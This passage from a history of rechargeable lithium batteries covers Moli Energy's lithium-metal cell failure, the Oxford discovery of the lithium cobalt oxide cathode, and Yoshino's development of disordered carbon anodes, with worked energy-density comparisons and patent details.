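Two days after the fire, Moli announced that damage during manufacture had caused an internal short circuit. Months later, in its final findings, the company instead blamed lithium metal itself, calling it inherently unstable and unsuited to portable electronics, which people discharge slowly over days and recharge within hours. David Wainwright, Moli's development manager and a colleague of Dahn's, compared the discovery to "running into a brick wall".

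Both findings can be true of the same phone, but they call for different remedies. Moli could have fixed a purely manufacturing problem with better machines and stricter inspection. But if ordinary use makes the anode unstable, even well-made cells gradually deteriorate, and the company needs a different anode. The final finding fits how lithium plates, since fast recharging encourages uneven growth. Slow discharge may also do harm, because it leaves finely divided lithium in contact with the electrolyte for longer.

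One fire among 10,000 phones is weak evidence for a failure rate, but it suggests how safe a consumer battery has to be. At that rate, even if each phone used ten cells, Moli's planned output of 20 million cells a year would have led to about 200 fires annually. A laboratory that tests a few hundred cells could easily miss a fault that rare. So the Molicel could work well in the laboratory, go on sale and power a phone even though its anode was not safe enough.

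Besides the fire, Moli had trouble building up sales, and it was spending C$1 million a month in 1988 and 1989. After the recall, the Toronto Stock Exchange suspended its shares in October, and Moli laid off 56 of its 192 employees. The provincial government called in a loan the following February, which put the company into receivership. A group of Japanese companies then bought it for C$5 million, after investors had put in C$120 million.

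Under its new owners, Moli switched to lithium-ion cells during the 1990s. By 2020 its successor, E-One Moli, was making roughly 10 million cells a month, about six times the annual output the original company had planned. This suggests that the company's earlier failure was not simply due to incompetence at making batteries, though the comparison is imperfect because the cathode, the owners and the market had changed along with the anode.

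### Other lithium metal cells

Several other companies brought rechargeable lithium metal cells to market before 1991. The table gives a selection from the figures of Reddy and colleagues.

| Cathode | Company and year | Voltage (V) | Energy density (Wh/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium disulfide | Exxon, 1978 | 2.1 | 130 |
| Sulfur dioxide with a lithium salt | Duracell, 1981 | 3.2 | 63 |
| Niobium triselenide | Bell Telephone Laboratories, 1983 | 2.0 | 95 |
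| Molybdenum disulfide | Moli Energy, 1987 | 1.8 | 52 |
| Manganese dioxide | Tadiran, 1989 | 3.0 | 50 |
| Vanadium oxide | Hydro-Québec, 1990 | 3.2 | 200 |

Moli's and Tadiran's lithium-metal cells stored less energy per kilogram than Sony's first lithium-ion battery, which stored roughly 80 Wh/kg, even though lithium metal holds over ten times as much charge per gram as lithium-filled carbon. Low-voltage or heavy cathodes, excess lithium and packaging offset this advantage, so buyers accepted the risks of lithium metal without getting much of its benefit.

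The manganese dioxide cell had an internal safety system, and *History of the lithium-ion battery* attributes its failure to charging time rather than to safety problems. The anode lasted only if users charged the battery over several hours, and too few would accept that. Designers could make lithium metal safer or longer-lasting by giving up something else, such as fast charging, but each compromise ruled out some of the devices that needed the battery. The history also lists a lithium battery with a vanadium oxide (V₃O₈) cathode among the products that makers withdrew for safety reasons.

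### Lithium metal in 2025 and 2026

Sony's battery avoided the problem by storing lithium in carbon, and most of the industry has done the same since. In the abstract of a September 2025 lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, Whittingham still named graphitic carbon as the dominant anode.

Lithium-ion cells store less energy than lithium metal cells, although estimates of the difference vary. Sandia says lithium metal cells store 50% more energy, while Labios (2019), writing about Meng's research, says they have twice the energy density. On those figures, a cell with a carbon anode stores between a third and a half less than it could with lithium metal. This loss is much smaller than the tenfold loss at the anode because the cell's weight also includes its cathode and casing.

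Researchers have kept trying to recover that energy. In 2016 the US Department of Energy set up the Battery500 consortium to reach 500 Wh/kg, about twice the figure for lithium-ion cells of the time, mainly by using lithium metal anodes. Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the degradation complexity of ultrahigh-energy lithium metal batteries*, report that cells can now achieve over 600 Wh/kg. Such cells also need an unusual cathode in which oxygen atoms as well as metal atoms give up electrons. Deng and colleagues link the reactions at both electrodes to distinct kinds of failure, so a cell that reaches high energy does not necessarily last long.

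Like Whittingham's cell with a copper anode and a LiTiS₂ cathode, some current designs, called anode-free cells, contain no lithium metal when they leave the factory. They avoid the heavy surplus of lithium, but the metal that plates onto the copper during charging can still react and burn. In *Impact of electrolyte and SEI passivity on thermal runaway*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured the heat from small-scale reactions between lithium and electrolyte to help explain how whole anode-free cells go into thermal runaway.

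Another approach replaces the liquid with a solid electrolyte, which could block needles and react less with the metal. Reddy and colleagues cite the French Bluecar and Bluebus, electric vehicles that use commercial solid-state batteries with a polymer electrolyte. Polymers conduct ions poorly at room temperature, so these batteries have to run hot, which is practical in a bus but not in a phone. Jun Liu, the director of Battery500, told Berkowitz in 2019 that even a solid electrolyte that conducts well is difficult to build into a real battery, cost aside.

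So the industry mostly avoided the lithium metal problem instead of solving it, except in particular uses. But carbon's continued dominance doesn't prove that lithium metal can't work. A new, safe lithium metal anode would have to displace factories that already make carbon-anode cells in enormous numbers, whereas in 1989 it would have had no lithium-ion product to compete with. As Dahn told Berkowitz, even a cheap and reliable new technology would at first sell for far more than existing cells.

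## Cobalt oxide, a higher-voltage cathode that already contains lithium

Replacing lithium metal with a safer anode lowers a cell's voltage, and cells with titanium disulfide cathodes already had a fairly low voltage. John Goodenough, an American physicist who became head of Oxford's Inorganic Chemistry Laboratory in 1976, concluded that a competitive lithium battery would need a different kind of cathode. In 1980 his group reported one made of lithium cobalt oxide (LiCoO₂), which Sony later used in its first lithium-ion battery.

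Before turning to batteries at Oxford, Goodenough worked on methanol fuel cells and on splitting water with sunlight, neither of which led to a practical device. He had already spent years studying metal oxides at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, so he had a good idea of how tightly different metals in an oxide hold their electrons, which largely determines a cathode's voltage.

### Why the cathode had to be an oxide

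Goodenough reasoned that no layered sulfide would give a higher voltage than titanium disulfide. With a sulfide cathode, replacing the lithium-metal anode with a safer lithium host would lower the cell's voltage too far for it to compete with nickel-metal hydride. A competitive cell therefore needed an oxide that could take in and release a lot of lithium quickly.

Nickel-metal hydride was not yet on sale in the late 1970s, but nickel-cadmium gives about the same voltage, so the argument is unchanged.

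Sulfur limits the voltage of sulfide cathodes. When a lithium ion enters a cathode, its electron settles on a metal atom, and the lower the energy level it falls into, the higher the voltage. A metal with lower levels than titanium can therefore raise the voltage, but only to a point, because sulfur's electrons lie not far below. If the metal's levels are too low, charging the cell removes electrons from the sulfur instead, and the voltage stops rising. Oxygen holds its electrons more tightly than sulfur does, so oxides can use metals with lower levels.

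The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2019) gives the same argument in terms of energy. A cathode releases more energy when it takes up a positive ion if it contains small atoms that strongly attract electrons, such as oxygen. Lithium also had to move fast enough between closely packed oxygen atoms, and Goodenough expected that it would.

### Starting with a full cathode

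Chemists could not replace the sulfur in titanium disulfide with oxygen and keep the same lithium-free layers. Van der Waals attraction holds sulfide sheets together even with no lithium between them. Between oxide sheets, the negatively charged oxygen ions repel each other more strongly than that attraction can offset, so oxides without lithium do not normally form such layers. Positive lithium ions between the sheets hold them together. Chemists therefore make the layered oxide with its lithium already in place, as LiMO₂ (where M is a metal), and then see how much lithium they can remove.

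A furnace can't produce the half-empty compound directly. *Electrochemical cell with new fast ion conductors* (Goodenough and Mizuchima, 1981), the Oxford group's US patent, explains that layered oxides with much of their lithium missing are unstable at high temperatures. (The patent misspells Koichi Mizushima's name.) Chemists in Bordeaux had made a similar sodium cobalt oxide by heating, but with no more than a tenth of the sodium missing. Charging a cell avoids the problem because it draws the lithium out at room temperature.

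Accounts differ on who suggested this. According to Goodenough, a 1978 Oxford undergraduate thesis on the structure of the LiMO₂ oxides reminded him of work he and Donald Wickham had done on lithium nickel oxide in the 1950s. He then decided to find out how much lithium he could remove from such a compound.

Phil Wiseman, a chemist in Goodenough's group, gives himself a larger part in *As pure as the driven snow*, an article in the Oxford chemistry department's magazine, Periodic. He recalls asking at Goodenough's blackboard, "How many lithium props could you remove before the oxide roof caved in?" Another Oxford chemist, Bill England, had been swapping the ions in oxides at low temperatures and found that layered lithium chromium oxide would exchange its ions, which suggested that lithium could move between the layers. The thesis and the blackboard question could both have led to the experiment,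 so the two accounts don't contradict each other, but they credit different people with the idea.

Chemists had described lithium nickel oxide by 1954 and lithium cobalt oxide by 1958, about twenty years before the Oxford group tried to take lithium out of them. Goodenough had already published on the nickel compound's magnetic properties. Chemists had little reason to remove the lithium until they wanted a high-voltage cathode for a rechargeable lithium cell.

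### What the Oxford group measured

Goodenough judged that chromium, cobalt and nickel all had low enough energy levels. He gave the work to Mizushima, a physicist from the University of Tokyo, and teamed him with Wiseman. They concentrated on the cobalt and nickel oxides, which they expected to conduct electrons well enough. Philip Jones, an undergraduate doing his research year, used X-rays to check whether the crystal kept its structure.

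To make LiCoO₂, the group heated pellets of lithium carbonate and cobalt carbonate in air at 900 °C for 20 hours, then fired them twice more. This was much easier than making titanium disulfide in a sealed tube. The test cell had a lithium metal anode and a solution of lithium tetrafluoroborate in propylene carbonate, so Mizushima had to work in a glove box (a sealed chamber with built-in gloves). Wiseman recalls in Periodic that Mizushima spent a painstaking year on the measurements before he was happy with them. He repeated them with a vanadium oxide electrode in place of the lithium, which lowered the cell's voltage and showed that electrolyte breakdown was not distorting the results.

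On charging, the reaction is

LiCoO₂ → Li₁₋ₓCoO₂ + x Li⁺ + x e⁻

The group could reversibly remove over half the lithium, at about 4 V against lithium. They removed more than 90% in some cases, but the cathode degraded with repeated cycling when they took out more than about half. It worked well at currents of up to 4 mA per square centimetre when it kept at least half its lithium.

X-ray measurements showed that the layers stayed stacked in order as half the lithium left. The crystal expanded by about 2.4% across the layers and hardly changed along them. With fewer positive ions between them, the oxygen layers pushed each other slightly further apart.

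Lithium moved more slowly in cobalt oxide than in titanium disulfide. The measured diffusion coefficient, 5 × 10⁻⁹ cm²/s, lets an ion travel about 0.04 mm in an hour, compared with 0.2 mm on the Academy's figure for the sulfide. The Oxford patent's figure for the sulfide is lower, about 10⁻⁸ cm²/s, which is only about twice the cobalt oxide value. Either way, using a fine powder largely solves the problem because the ions have only a short distance to cover.

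Lithium nickel oxide also gave about 4 V, but some nickel ions always ended up in the lithium layers, where they obstructed the lithium. In the cobalt compound, the lithium and cobalt sat in almost completely separate layers. The nickel cell needed considerably more extra voltage than the cobalt cell to drive a current.

By 1980 Mizushima had returned to Tokyo, so Wiseman drafted the seven-page paper, which he says had no referees. *Oxford and the Lithium Ion Battery* (Lofthouse, 2019) names Mizushima, Jones and Wiseman alongside Goodenough as the pioneers of the work. Jones had left chemistry for the Royal Air Force after his research year. Wiseman tracked him down in France ten days before Oxford put up a plaque to the discovery, and Jones did not know that anyone had published his results.

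### Godshall's work at Stanford

Ned Godshall, a doctoral student in Whittingham's old group at Stanford, was studying the same compound at about the same time. Godshall's cells, intended for electric cars and power stations, used a molten-salt electrolyte and ran at 350 to 500 °C. Earlier cells of this type had iron sulfide cathodes, and the Stanford group wanted to use oxides instead because the sulfide cathodes corroded the surrounding parts.

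In *Ternary compound electrode for lithium cells*, a patent filed in July 1980, Raistrick, Godshall and Huggins compared manganese, iron and cobalt oxides. LiCoO₂ performed best, taking in three lithium atoms per cobalt atom at 1.34 V against a lithium-aluminium anode, or about 1.6 V against lithium metal.

Oxford removed lithium from LiCoO₂, whereas Stanford added more. The patent gives the equation only for the iron compound, but the cobalt one would be

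3 Li + LiCoO₂ → 2 Li₂O + Co

This reaction breaks the layered crystal down into lithium oxide and cobalt metal. *Relationships among electrochemical, thermodynamic, and oxygen potential quantities*, a later Stanford paper, reports in its abstract that such reactions are reversible at 400 °C. But they are not intercalation, and they need an anode that already contains lithium.

By coincidence, both patents give a theoretical energy density of 1.11 kWh/kg for cobalt oxide with lithium. Stanford's figure comes from three lithium atoms at a low voltage, and Oxford's from less than one at a high voltage.

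The Stanford group published slightly earlier, in the same 1980 volume of the *Materials Research Bulletin*. Some histories also credit Godshall with a 4 V cobalt oxide cell in 1979. The patent does not support this, since every cell voltage it lists is below 1.4 V. Its legal claims are much broader than its experiments, and one covers any lithium cell, at any temperature, with a compound of lithium, cobalt and oxygen in its positive electrode. Godshall's group independently recognized that LiCoO₂ could be a good cathode material, so at least two groups were looking at lithium metal oxides by 1980. But the patents indicate that the reaction used in lithium-ion batteries came from Oxford.

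### Could a sulfide cell have competed?

In *Designing Lithium-Ion Battery Cathodes*, the slides for his Nobel lecture, Goodenough (2019) says that a battery's running time depends on its voltage multiplied by the amount of lithium it stores. Titanium disulfide stores more usable lithium per gram than cobalt oxide, but at a lower voltage. Whether a sulfide cell with a safe anode could have competed therefore depends on how much of the voltage difference its extra capacity would have offset.

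Suppose the anode is petroleum coke, at 0.5 V against lithium. Coke holds about one lithium atom for every twelve carbon atoms (186 mAh per gram), half as much as graphite. Suppose also that LiTiS₂ gives up all its lithium at 2.4 V, the voltage Goodenough uses, and that LiCoO₂ gives up half its lithium at 4 V. The table shows what each cell needs to deliver one mole of electrons, or 26.8 Ah.

| | LiTiS₂ and coke | LiCoO₂ and coke |
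|---|---|---|
| Cell voltage | 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9 V | 4.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 V |
| Mass of cathode material | 119 g | 2 × 97.9 = 196 g |
| Mass of coke | 144 g | 144 g |
| Energy | 50.9 Wh | 93.8 Wh |
| Energy per kilogram of active material | 194 Wh/kg | 276 Wh/kg |

Goodenough's claim holds up if the anode is coke. The oxide cell then stores about 42% more energy per kilogram than the sulfide cell, even though half its lithium never moves. The same calculation for nickel-cadmium, counting the water that takes part in the reaction, gives about 194 Wh/kg, the same as for the sulfide cell. A sulfide cell with a coke anode would in theory have stored no more energy per kilogram than a battery already on sale, and it would have needed a flammable electrolyte and a very dry factory.

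The difference is larger by volume, which matters in a small device. Cobalt oxide is dense, so two moles of LiCoO₂ take up about 39 cubic centimetres, almost the same as one mole of LiTiS₂. The two cells would therefore need almost the same volume of active material, and the oxide cell would store 84% more energy per litre.

These theoretical maximums leave out the packaging, the electrolyte, the cost of the materials, and the lithium that a carbon anode permanently uses up in forming its protective film. They also treat each voltage as constant, but titanium disulfide averages closer to 2.17 V over a full discharge, which would cut the sulfide cell to about 170 Wh/kg.

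The choice of anode matters even more. The oxide offered little extra energy by weight to anyone who planned to keep the lithium-metal anode, with which it would give about 550 Wh/kg, against 540 for the sulfide. The Oxford patent's figures suggest a much bigger advantage, 1,110 against 480 Wh/kg, but they count nearly all the lithium in the oxide, including the part that the cathode could not give up repeatedly without damage.

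With a graphite anode, which sits at roughly 0.15 V and holds one lithium atom per six carbon atoms, the sulfide cell would reach about 316 Wh/kg. That is well above nickel-cadmium and also above cobalt oxide with coke, but below the roughly 385 Wh/kg that cobalt oxide would reach with graphite. A sulfide cell might therefore have competed on energy per unit weight if graphite had worked as an anode in 1980, but chemists didn't find a suitable liquid electrolyte for graphite until about ten years later.

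### Higher voltage and built-in lithium

The LiCoO₂ cathode provided a high voltage and already contained lithium. The carbon anode that Yoshino patented in 1985 could not work without lithium from the cathode, and a battery using that anode would not have been worth selling without the high voltage.

The carbon anode contains no lithium when the cell is assembled. Yoshino (2019) points out that all the lithium in a completely discharged lithium-ion cell is in the cathode, and the first charge moves some of it into the carbon. If the cathode contained no lithium, the manufacturer would have to load the carbon with lithium first. Lithium-filled carbon reacts with air and moisture, so this would bring back some of the handling problems of lithium metal.

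LiCoO₂ combined built-in lithium with high voltage, which earlier cathodes had offered only separately, and its voltage was higher than theirs. Whittingham's patent had already covered a cell with a LiTiS₂ cathode, so the International Year of Crystallography website is too generous in calling LiCoO₂ the first positive electrode to act as the battery's source of lithium. Sanyo's disposable 3 V cells had high voltage, but their manganese dioxide cathodes had no built-in lithium.

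The cathode's combination of high voltage and built-in lithium was partly a consequence of the chemistry. Goodenough chose an oxide for its voltage, and he had to start with one that already contained lithium because the lithium held its layers together. But his group also saw that the high voltage could help with the anode. In the 1980 paper, as quoted by Wiseman, they wrote that high voltages "permit consideration of" an insertion compound for the negative electrode. That would make a rocking-chair cell, in which lithium ions move back and forth between two host materials and the cell needs no lithium metal.

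The Oxford patent claims such a cell, with a LiCoO₂ cathode and a titanium disulfide anode. It would have avoided lithium metal, but at around 1.6 V and 140 Wh/kg of active material, it would have stored less energy than nickel-cadmium. The cell's voltage was low because the anode's voltage was high as well as the cathode's. The group had the design of a lithium-ion battery but lacked a good anode material.

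Later cathodes help show how much the higher voltage and the built-in lithium each mattered. Cobalt is expensive and toxic, so Goodenough's group looked for replacements. In 1997 they published lithium iron phosphate, which gives only 3.45 V, but manufacturers have used it widely. According to the crystallography website, every commercially successful positive electrode since LiCoO₂ has supplied the cell's lithium. So battery makers have sometimes accepted a lower voltage for a cheaper or more stable material, but they have kept the built-in lithium.

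### The patent and the missing buyers

Oxford did not patent the cathode. Open's *In Memoriam* reports that Goodenough signed the rights over to Britain's Atomic Energy Research Establishment, the government laboratory at Harwell, and made no money from his lithium-ion work. Bruce Tofield at Harwell had already arranged European Community funding for the project. Sorting out the grants was complicated because the US Air Force was supporting Mizushima and Oxford did not yet have a company to manage its inventions. Wiseman went with Goodenough to sign the patent documents and remembers him saying that nobody would get rich from them.

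Wiseman says that Harwell's royalties from the patent ran to tens of millions, though he isn't sure of the amount. Harwell received them only after other companies had tried to overturn the patent. In 1989 the man who had written it phoned Wiseman to say that a large Japanese company was challenging it, and Wiseman helped to refute the objections. Sony later argued that someone had disclosed the invention before the patent application, which could have made the patent worthless. Wiseman had presented early results at a private meeting during a conference in Brussels in January 1979. He helped to show that another speaker, who gave a public talk, had added material from Wiseman's talk only when writing up his own afterwards. Wiseman eventually received a consultancy fee of £500, which left him with £450 after the £50 he had spent on a lithium-ion battery to see what was inside.

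The cobalt oxide cathode earned no royalties in the early 1980s. Goodenough says no battery company in England, the rest of Europe or the United States wanted a licence, because the companies "could not imagine starting with a discharged battery". The University of Chicago Magazine gives the same explanation, but that account also comes from Goodenough.

The unfamiliar idea of a cell that had to be charged before use may well have put some companies off. Makers of disposable cells were used to selling batteries that worked straight out of the packet, and a lithium metal anode is charged from the start. But the idea was not entirely new to industry, since Exxon had patented a cell that left the factory discharged. Companies also had more practical reasons to hesitate. Oxford had a cathode but no suitable anode to make a safe battery with it, and cobalt was expensive, which Wiseman says was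 Goodenough's main worry.

Replacing titanium disulfide with cobalt oxide raised the voltage but did not make the cell safe. Wiseman worried about the material's stability. One evening, while the group was trying to scale up the work, an accident forced them to call the fire brigade. He now describes it as thermal runaway. When he heard about the Japanese challenge in 1989, his reaction was to wait for the makers' batteries to catch fire.

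Interest in batteries at Oxford also faded as oil prices fell, and Goodenough left for Texas in 1986. By then Yoshino had read the 1980 paper and put the Oxford cathode into a cell with a carbon anode.

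## Carbon anodes and the electrolyte that protects them

To use lithium cobalt oxide without lithium metal, chemists needed a light anode that could take in lithium and had a low voltage against it. Carbon looked suitable, but graphite, its most promising form, fell apart in the liquid electrolytes of the time.

### Rocking-chair cells

Both electrodes of a rocking-chair cell are hosts, so no lithium metal forms as long as the anode takes in every ion that arrives. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences traces the two-host design to 1938, when Walter Rüdorff, who later put lithium into titanium disulfide, moved hydrogen sulfate ions between two graphite electrodes. His cell showed that ions could travel back and forth between two hosts, but not that graphite could be a lithium anode. Graphite loses electrons when it takes in hydrogen sulfate ions, which are negative, but gains electrons when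 it takes in lithium.

In the late 1970s Michel Armand, a French electrochemist, proposed cells whose two electrodes would be different host materials for lithium. M. Lazzari and Bruno Scrosati at the University of Rome built one in 1980, with an anode of lithium tungsten dioxide and a cathode of titanium disulfide. It worked, but tungsten is heavy. A mole of LiWO₂ weighs about 223 g, so even if it gives up all its lithium it delivers only 0.12 Ah per gram, about a third as much as lithium-filled graphite. The cell's voltage also had to be lower than the roughly 2.2 V that titanium disulfide gives against lithium metal.

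The Oxford patent's rocking-chair cell also had a low voltage because of its titanium disulfide anode. So by 1980 several groups knew how to avoid lithium metal, but they did not have a light host material with a low voltage against lithium.

### Why graphite failed at first

Graphite is a stack of flat, weakly attached carbon sheets, each one atom thick, and lithium can enter the gaps between them much as it does in titanium disulfide. When full, as LiC₆, it holds a mole of lithium in 72 g of carbon, so its capacity is

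26.8 ÷ 72 = 0.372 Ah per gram, or 372 mAh/g

This is the usual figure for graphite. Unlike the 0.34 Ah per gram of earlier sections, it leaves out the lithium's weight.

Asenbauer, Eisenmann and colleagues (2020), in *The success story of graphite as a lithium-ion anode material*, note that chemists have known since 1975 how to make LiC₆ from graphite and molten lithium or compressed lithium powder. After a first, dilute stage, lithium entering graphite concentrates in every fourth gap between the carbon sheets, then every third and every second, and finally fills them all. The spacing between sheets grows by only about 10%, from 0.335 to 0.370 nanometres. Nearly all of this happens between 0.25 and 0.01 V against lithium, so using a graphite anode reduces the cell's voltage very little.

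The liquid electrolyte damaged the graphite. A lithium ion in a liquid electrolyte has solvent molecules attached to it. In propylene carbonate, the solvent that Harris, Whittingham and the Oxford group had all used, those molecules entered the graphite with the ion and forced the sheets apart. Carbonate solvents also break down at about 0.8 V against lithium, well above the voltage at which graphite takes up lithium. The solvent therefore decomposed in and around the graphite, the sheets split off, and each split exposed fresh carbon to more solvent. The charging current destroyed the electrolyte and the electrode instead of storing lithium.

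Rachid Yazami and Philippe Touzain avoided this problem by using a solid polymer electrolyte, which has no small, loose solvent molecules that can slip between the sheets. In 1983 they reported that lithium could go in and out of graphite reversibly, a result that Asenbauer and colleagues count as the first success. It was good evidence that graphite could work as an anode and that the liquid electrolytes had caused the earlier failures. But polymer electrolytes have to run hot, so the experiment did not provide a battery for portable devices.

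Samar Basu at Bell Laboratories instead made anodes from graphite that already contained lithium. He obtained US patents on them in 1981 and 1983, the second for cells that work at room temperature. Such an anode can supply the lithium for a cathode that has none, which suited the cathodes of the time. However, lithium-filled graphite is almost as awkward to handle in a factory as lithium metal.

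Yazami and Basu both have a strong claim to the idea of a graphite anode, and both worked on it before Yoshino turned to carbon. But neither had found a common liquid electrolyte in which ordinary graphite, starting without lithium, would survive being charged from a lithium-containing cathode. The graphite cells that manufacturers later sold depended on such an electrolyte.

### Yoshino's plastic anode

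Yoshino's work with a plastic called polyacetylene led him to carbon. Polyacetylene is a long chain of carbon atoms with alternating single and double bonds. Some of the electrons in the double bonds can move along the whole chain, so in principle the plastic conducts electricity. Most attempts to make a conducting version failed until Hideki Shirakawa produced a silvery, highly conductive film in the 1970s.

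An outside voltage can pull electrons out of polyacetylene or push extra ones in, and the process is reversible, so the plastic can serve as either electrode. As Yoshino explains, most researchers removed electrons and used it as a cathode, because that form was stable in air and water and gave 4 V or more. When he began his research in 1981, he instead added electrons and used it as an anode, because the lithium metal anode was keeping rechargeable cells off the market. The polyacetylene anode proved highly stable as long as no water reached it.

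The plastic improved steadily as an anode, but Yoshino could not find a cathode to test it with in a complete cell. He lists fifteen of the main cathode materials of the early 1980s, including titanium disulfide, molybdenum trisulfide and vanadium pentoxide. Chemists had designed them for use with lithium metal, so none contained lithium. Polyacetylene contained none either, so a cell that combined it with one of these cathodes would have had almost no lithium to move between its electrodes.

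Exxon's LiTiS₂ cathode did contain lithium, but its voltage was low, and Yoshino does not mention it.

He spent months without a suitable cathode. On the last working day of 1982, while clearing up his office, he found some research papers that he had never got around to reading, and he had a free afternoon. One was the Oxford group's 1980 paper on lithium cobalt oxide. According to Yoshino, it said that the group had not found a suitable anode. He immediately wrote down the reaction that would charge a cell made from the two materials, with PA standing for polyacetylene:

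PA + LiCoO₂ → PAˣ⁻(Li⁺)ₓ + Li₁₋ₓCoO₂

The lithium ions settle beside the plastic's chains and balance the charge of the added electrons. Early in 1983 his team tried this in a test tube and it worked. He filed a patent the same year.

The paper had been in print for about two years by then, so the delay between the cathode and the first cell of this type was partly due to the time Yoshino took to find it. He might have found it sooner with a better search, or much later if he had been busier that afternoon. He calls it a miracle that the work of Shirakawa, Goodenough and the theoretical chemist Kenichi Fukui came together when he was in a position to use it. Polyacetylene gave Yoshino a reason to look for a cathode like Goodenough's, but the battery that eventually went on sale contained none, and another anode researcher with the same need could have found the paper another way.

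### From plastic to carbon fibre

Heat damaged polyacetylene, and sealing the cell could not prevent this, though it could prevent damage from oxygen. Polyacetylene also had a low density, 1.2 g per cubic centimetre, so a battery with a polyacetylene anode took up almost as much space as a lead-acid battery of the same capacity, although it was much lighter. Its bulk ruled it out for small devices even if someone solved the heat problem.

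Yoshino's team looked for a denser material with the same alternating bonds. Carbon, at over 2 g per cubic centimetre, was the obvious candidate. They collected carbon samples from manufacturers and tested them as anodes, but by 1984 none had worked and the research had stalled.

The sample that worked came from another part of Asahi Kasei. A fibre research centre in southern Japan was developing vapour-grown carbon fibre, which grows from the wall of a furnace when a hydrocarbon gas such as benzene breaks down at about 1,000 °C. Yoshino explains that carbon made at such a low temperature is usually very disordered, but these fibres were more ordered than usual, and this intermediate degree of order let lithium move in and out. In 1985 he filed a patent on a cell with a carbon anode and a lithium cobalt oxide cathode.

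Yoshino, Sanechika and Nakajima describe one of the fibre cells in *Secondary battery*, the US version of that patent. They passed benzene containing 1% of an iron compound through a tube at up to 1,200 °C, which produced 7.1 g of fibres roughly 4 micrometres thick in about 15 minutes. An anode made from 5 mg of the fibre took in 0.15 lithium ions per carbon atom, close to graphite's maximum of 0.167 (one per six carbon atoms). The charged cell gave 3.9 V and lost 7% of its charge in 30 days.

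The cathode in this test was a sheet of lithium cobalt oxide 1 mm thick and 5 square centimetres in area. Even if half the sheet was empty space, it could have supplied around a hundred times as much lithium as the fibres took in. In Whittingham's test cell, the anode had the surplus instead. The fibre test is good evidence that the carbon could accept and release lithium, but losing some lithium on each cycle would barely affect a cell with so much to spare. A commercial cell has to balance the two electrodes, so it cannot carry such a large surplus.

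### Why disordered carbon held together

The patent covers much more than fibre. It defines a class of carbons by three measurements: a surface area between 0.1 and 100 square metres per gram, a density ρ between 1.70 and 2.18 g per cubic centimetre, and a crystal thickness L, in ångströms (tenths of a nanometre), within the range

10 < L < 120ρ − 189

L is the average height of the orderly stacks of sheets inside the carbon. For petroleum coke with a density of 2.13, the upper limit on L is about 67 ångströms. The coke that Yoshino and colleagues tested had an L of 46 ångströms, or about 13 sheets, while the commercial graphite they tried had stacks more than 1,000 ångströms high, or about 300 sheets.

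The table gives some of their results. "Charge returned" is the Coulombic efficiency.

| Carbon | Crystal thickness (nm) | Lithium ions per carbon atom | Charge returned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthracene oil (from coal tar), heated to 1,400 °C | 4.5 | 0.11 | 94 |
| The same carbon, heated to 3,000 °C | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Vapour-grown fibre, 0.2 micrometres thick | 4.5 | 0.14 | 93 |
| Vinyl chloride, heated to 1,000 °C | under 1 | 0.11 | 67 |
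| Commercial graphite powder | over 100 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows are the most informative because they come from one batch of carbon. Strong heat lined up the carbon sheets into graphite and made a working anode useless. The problem was therefore the order of the sheets, not an impurity in particular samples. Yoshino and colleagues call this an unexpected discovery. Researchers who wanted to use graphite as a cathode for negative ions had been heating carbon to about 3,000 °C to make it as ordered as possible.

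Carbons with too little order also performed poorly, which the patent attributes to side reactions on their large surface area. The vinyl chloride carbon, for example, had a surface area of 755 square metres per gram.

Coke's success is usually explained by its mix of small stacks of orderly sheets and disordered carbon. Lithium enters the stacks, while the disordered carbon around them holds the sheets together, so solvent cannot easily force them apart. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences presents this explanation as the researchers' assumption. The heating experiment fits it well but doesn't prove it, since heating also changes the surface where the electrolyte reacts.

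### Which carbon came first

Accounts of the 1985 breakthrough differ on which carbon Yoshino used. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits petroleum coke but also says that he tried vapour-grown fibre before it. Yoshino says the fibre completed the combination of carbon and lithium cobalt oxide. His patent supports both materials, since it includes working cells with each, as well as with several other carbons. Its first example uses carbon from anthracene oil.

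Most likely, fibre was the first carbon to work in Yoshino's laboratory, coke was the first in a commercial battery, and graphite came later. Descriptions of the 1985 cell as a graphite battery are wrong, because the patent excludes graphite by its density and describes it as hardly practicable for an anode.

Sources similarly disagree about when the lithium-ion battery itself began. Yoshino dates it to his polyacetylene cell of 1983, but *Akira Yoshino*, from his company, Asahi Kasei, dates the battery's basic configuration to the switch to carbon in 1985. The later date fits modern usage better, because Yoshino himself defines today's lithium-ion battery by its carbon anode and lithium-containing oxide cathode.

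Other companies were working on carbon anodes at about the same time, or slightly earlier. In their patent, Yoshino and colleagues cite Japanese applications, published in 1983 and 1984, that proposed carbonized phenolic fibres and graphite as anodes, but dismiss both as impractical. In *Secondary battery using non-aqueous solvent*, Hiratsuka, Sato and colleagues (1987) patented an anode of partly ordered carbon for Mitsubishi Petrochemical and Toshiba Battery. They specified crystals up to 150 ångströms thick and sheets at least 3.37 ångströms apart, limits that overlap with Yoshino's.

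The European version, also called *Secondary battery using non-aqueous solvent* (1996), gives 30 April 1985 as the date of the first Japanese filings. The European record of *Secondary battery* (1987) shows that Asahi Kasei filed its own European application on 7 May 1986. An applicant can normally claim the date of an earlier filing only if that filing is at most twelve months old, so Asahi Kasei's claim to the carbon almost certainly dates from 7 May 1985 or later, at least a week after its rivals' first filings.

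Filing dates don't show who did the experiments first, and the rivals' abstract does not mention lithium cobalt oxide. But if two teams filed on nearly the same kind of carbon at about the same time, someone in Japan would probably have had a disordered carbon anode by the mid-1980s even without Yoshino or his company's fibre division.

### The impact test

Replacing lithium metal with carbon should have made the cell safer, but Yoshino did not know whether it would be safe enough for the public. No standard tests existed for this kind of battery, so his team chose more than ten based on the tests for similar products. They considered running them on the riverbank near their research centre but expected the local authority to refuse permission. Asahi Kasei's explosives division let them use its testing site in the mountains of southern Japan instead.

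The carbon-anode cell passed the steel-weight test and showed no sign of danger an hour later, whereas a lithium metal cell burned in the same test. Yoshino says the result guaranteed that the research could continue. He later told the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan that he was not sure lithium-ion batteries would ever have reached mass production if his team's tests had failed.

A charged carbon anode still contains reactive lithium, and the electrolyte around it can still burn. The lithium is probably less dangerous in carbon because it has to diffuse out of a solid before it can react, and there is no metal to melt and spread. The test shows that a crushed cell need not catch fire, the failure that worried Yoshino most, but testing a handful of cells would not reveal rare manufacturing faults.

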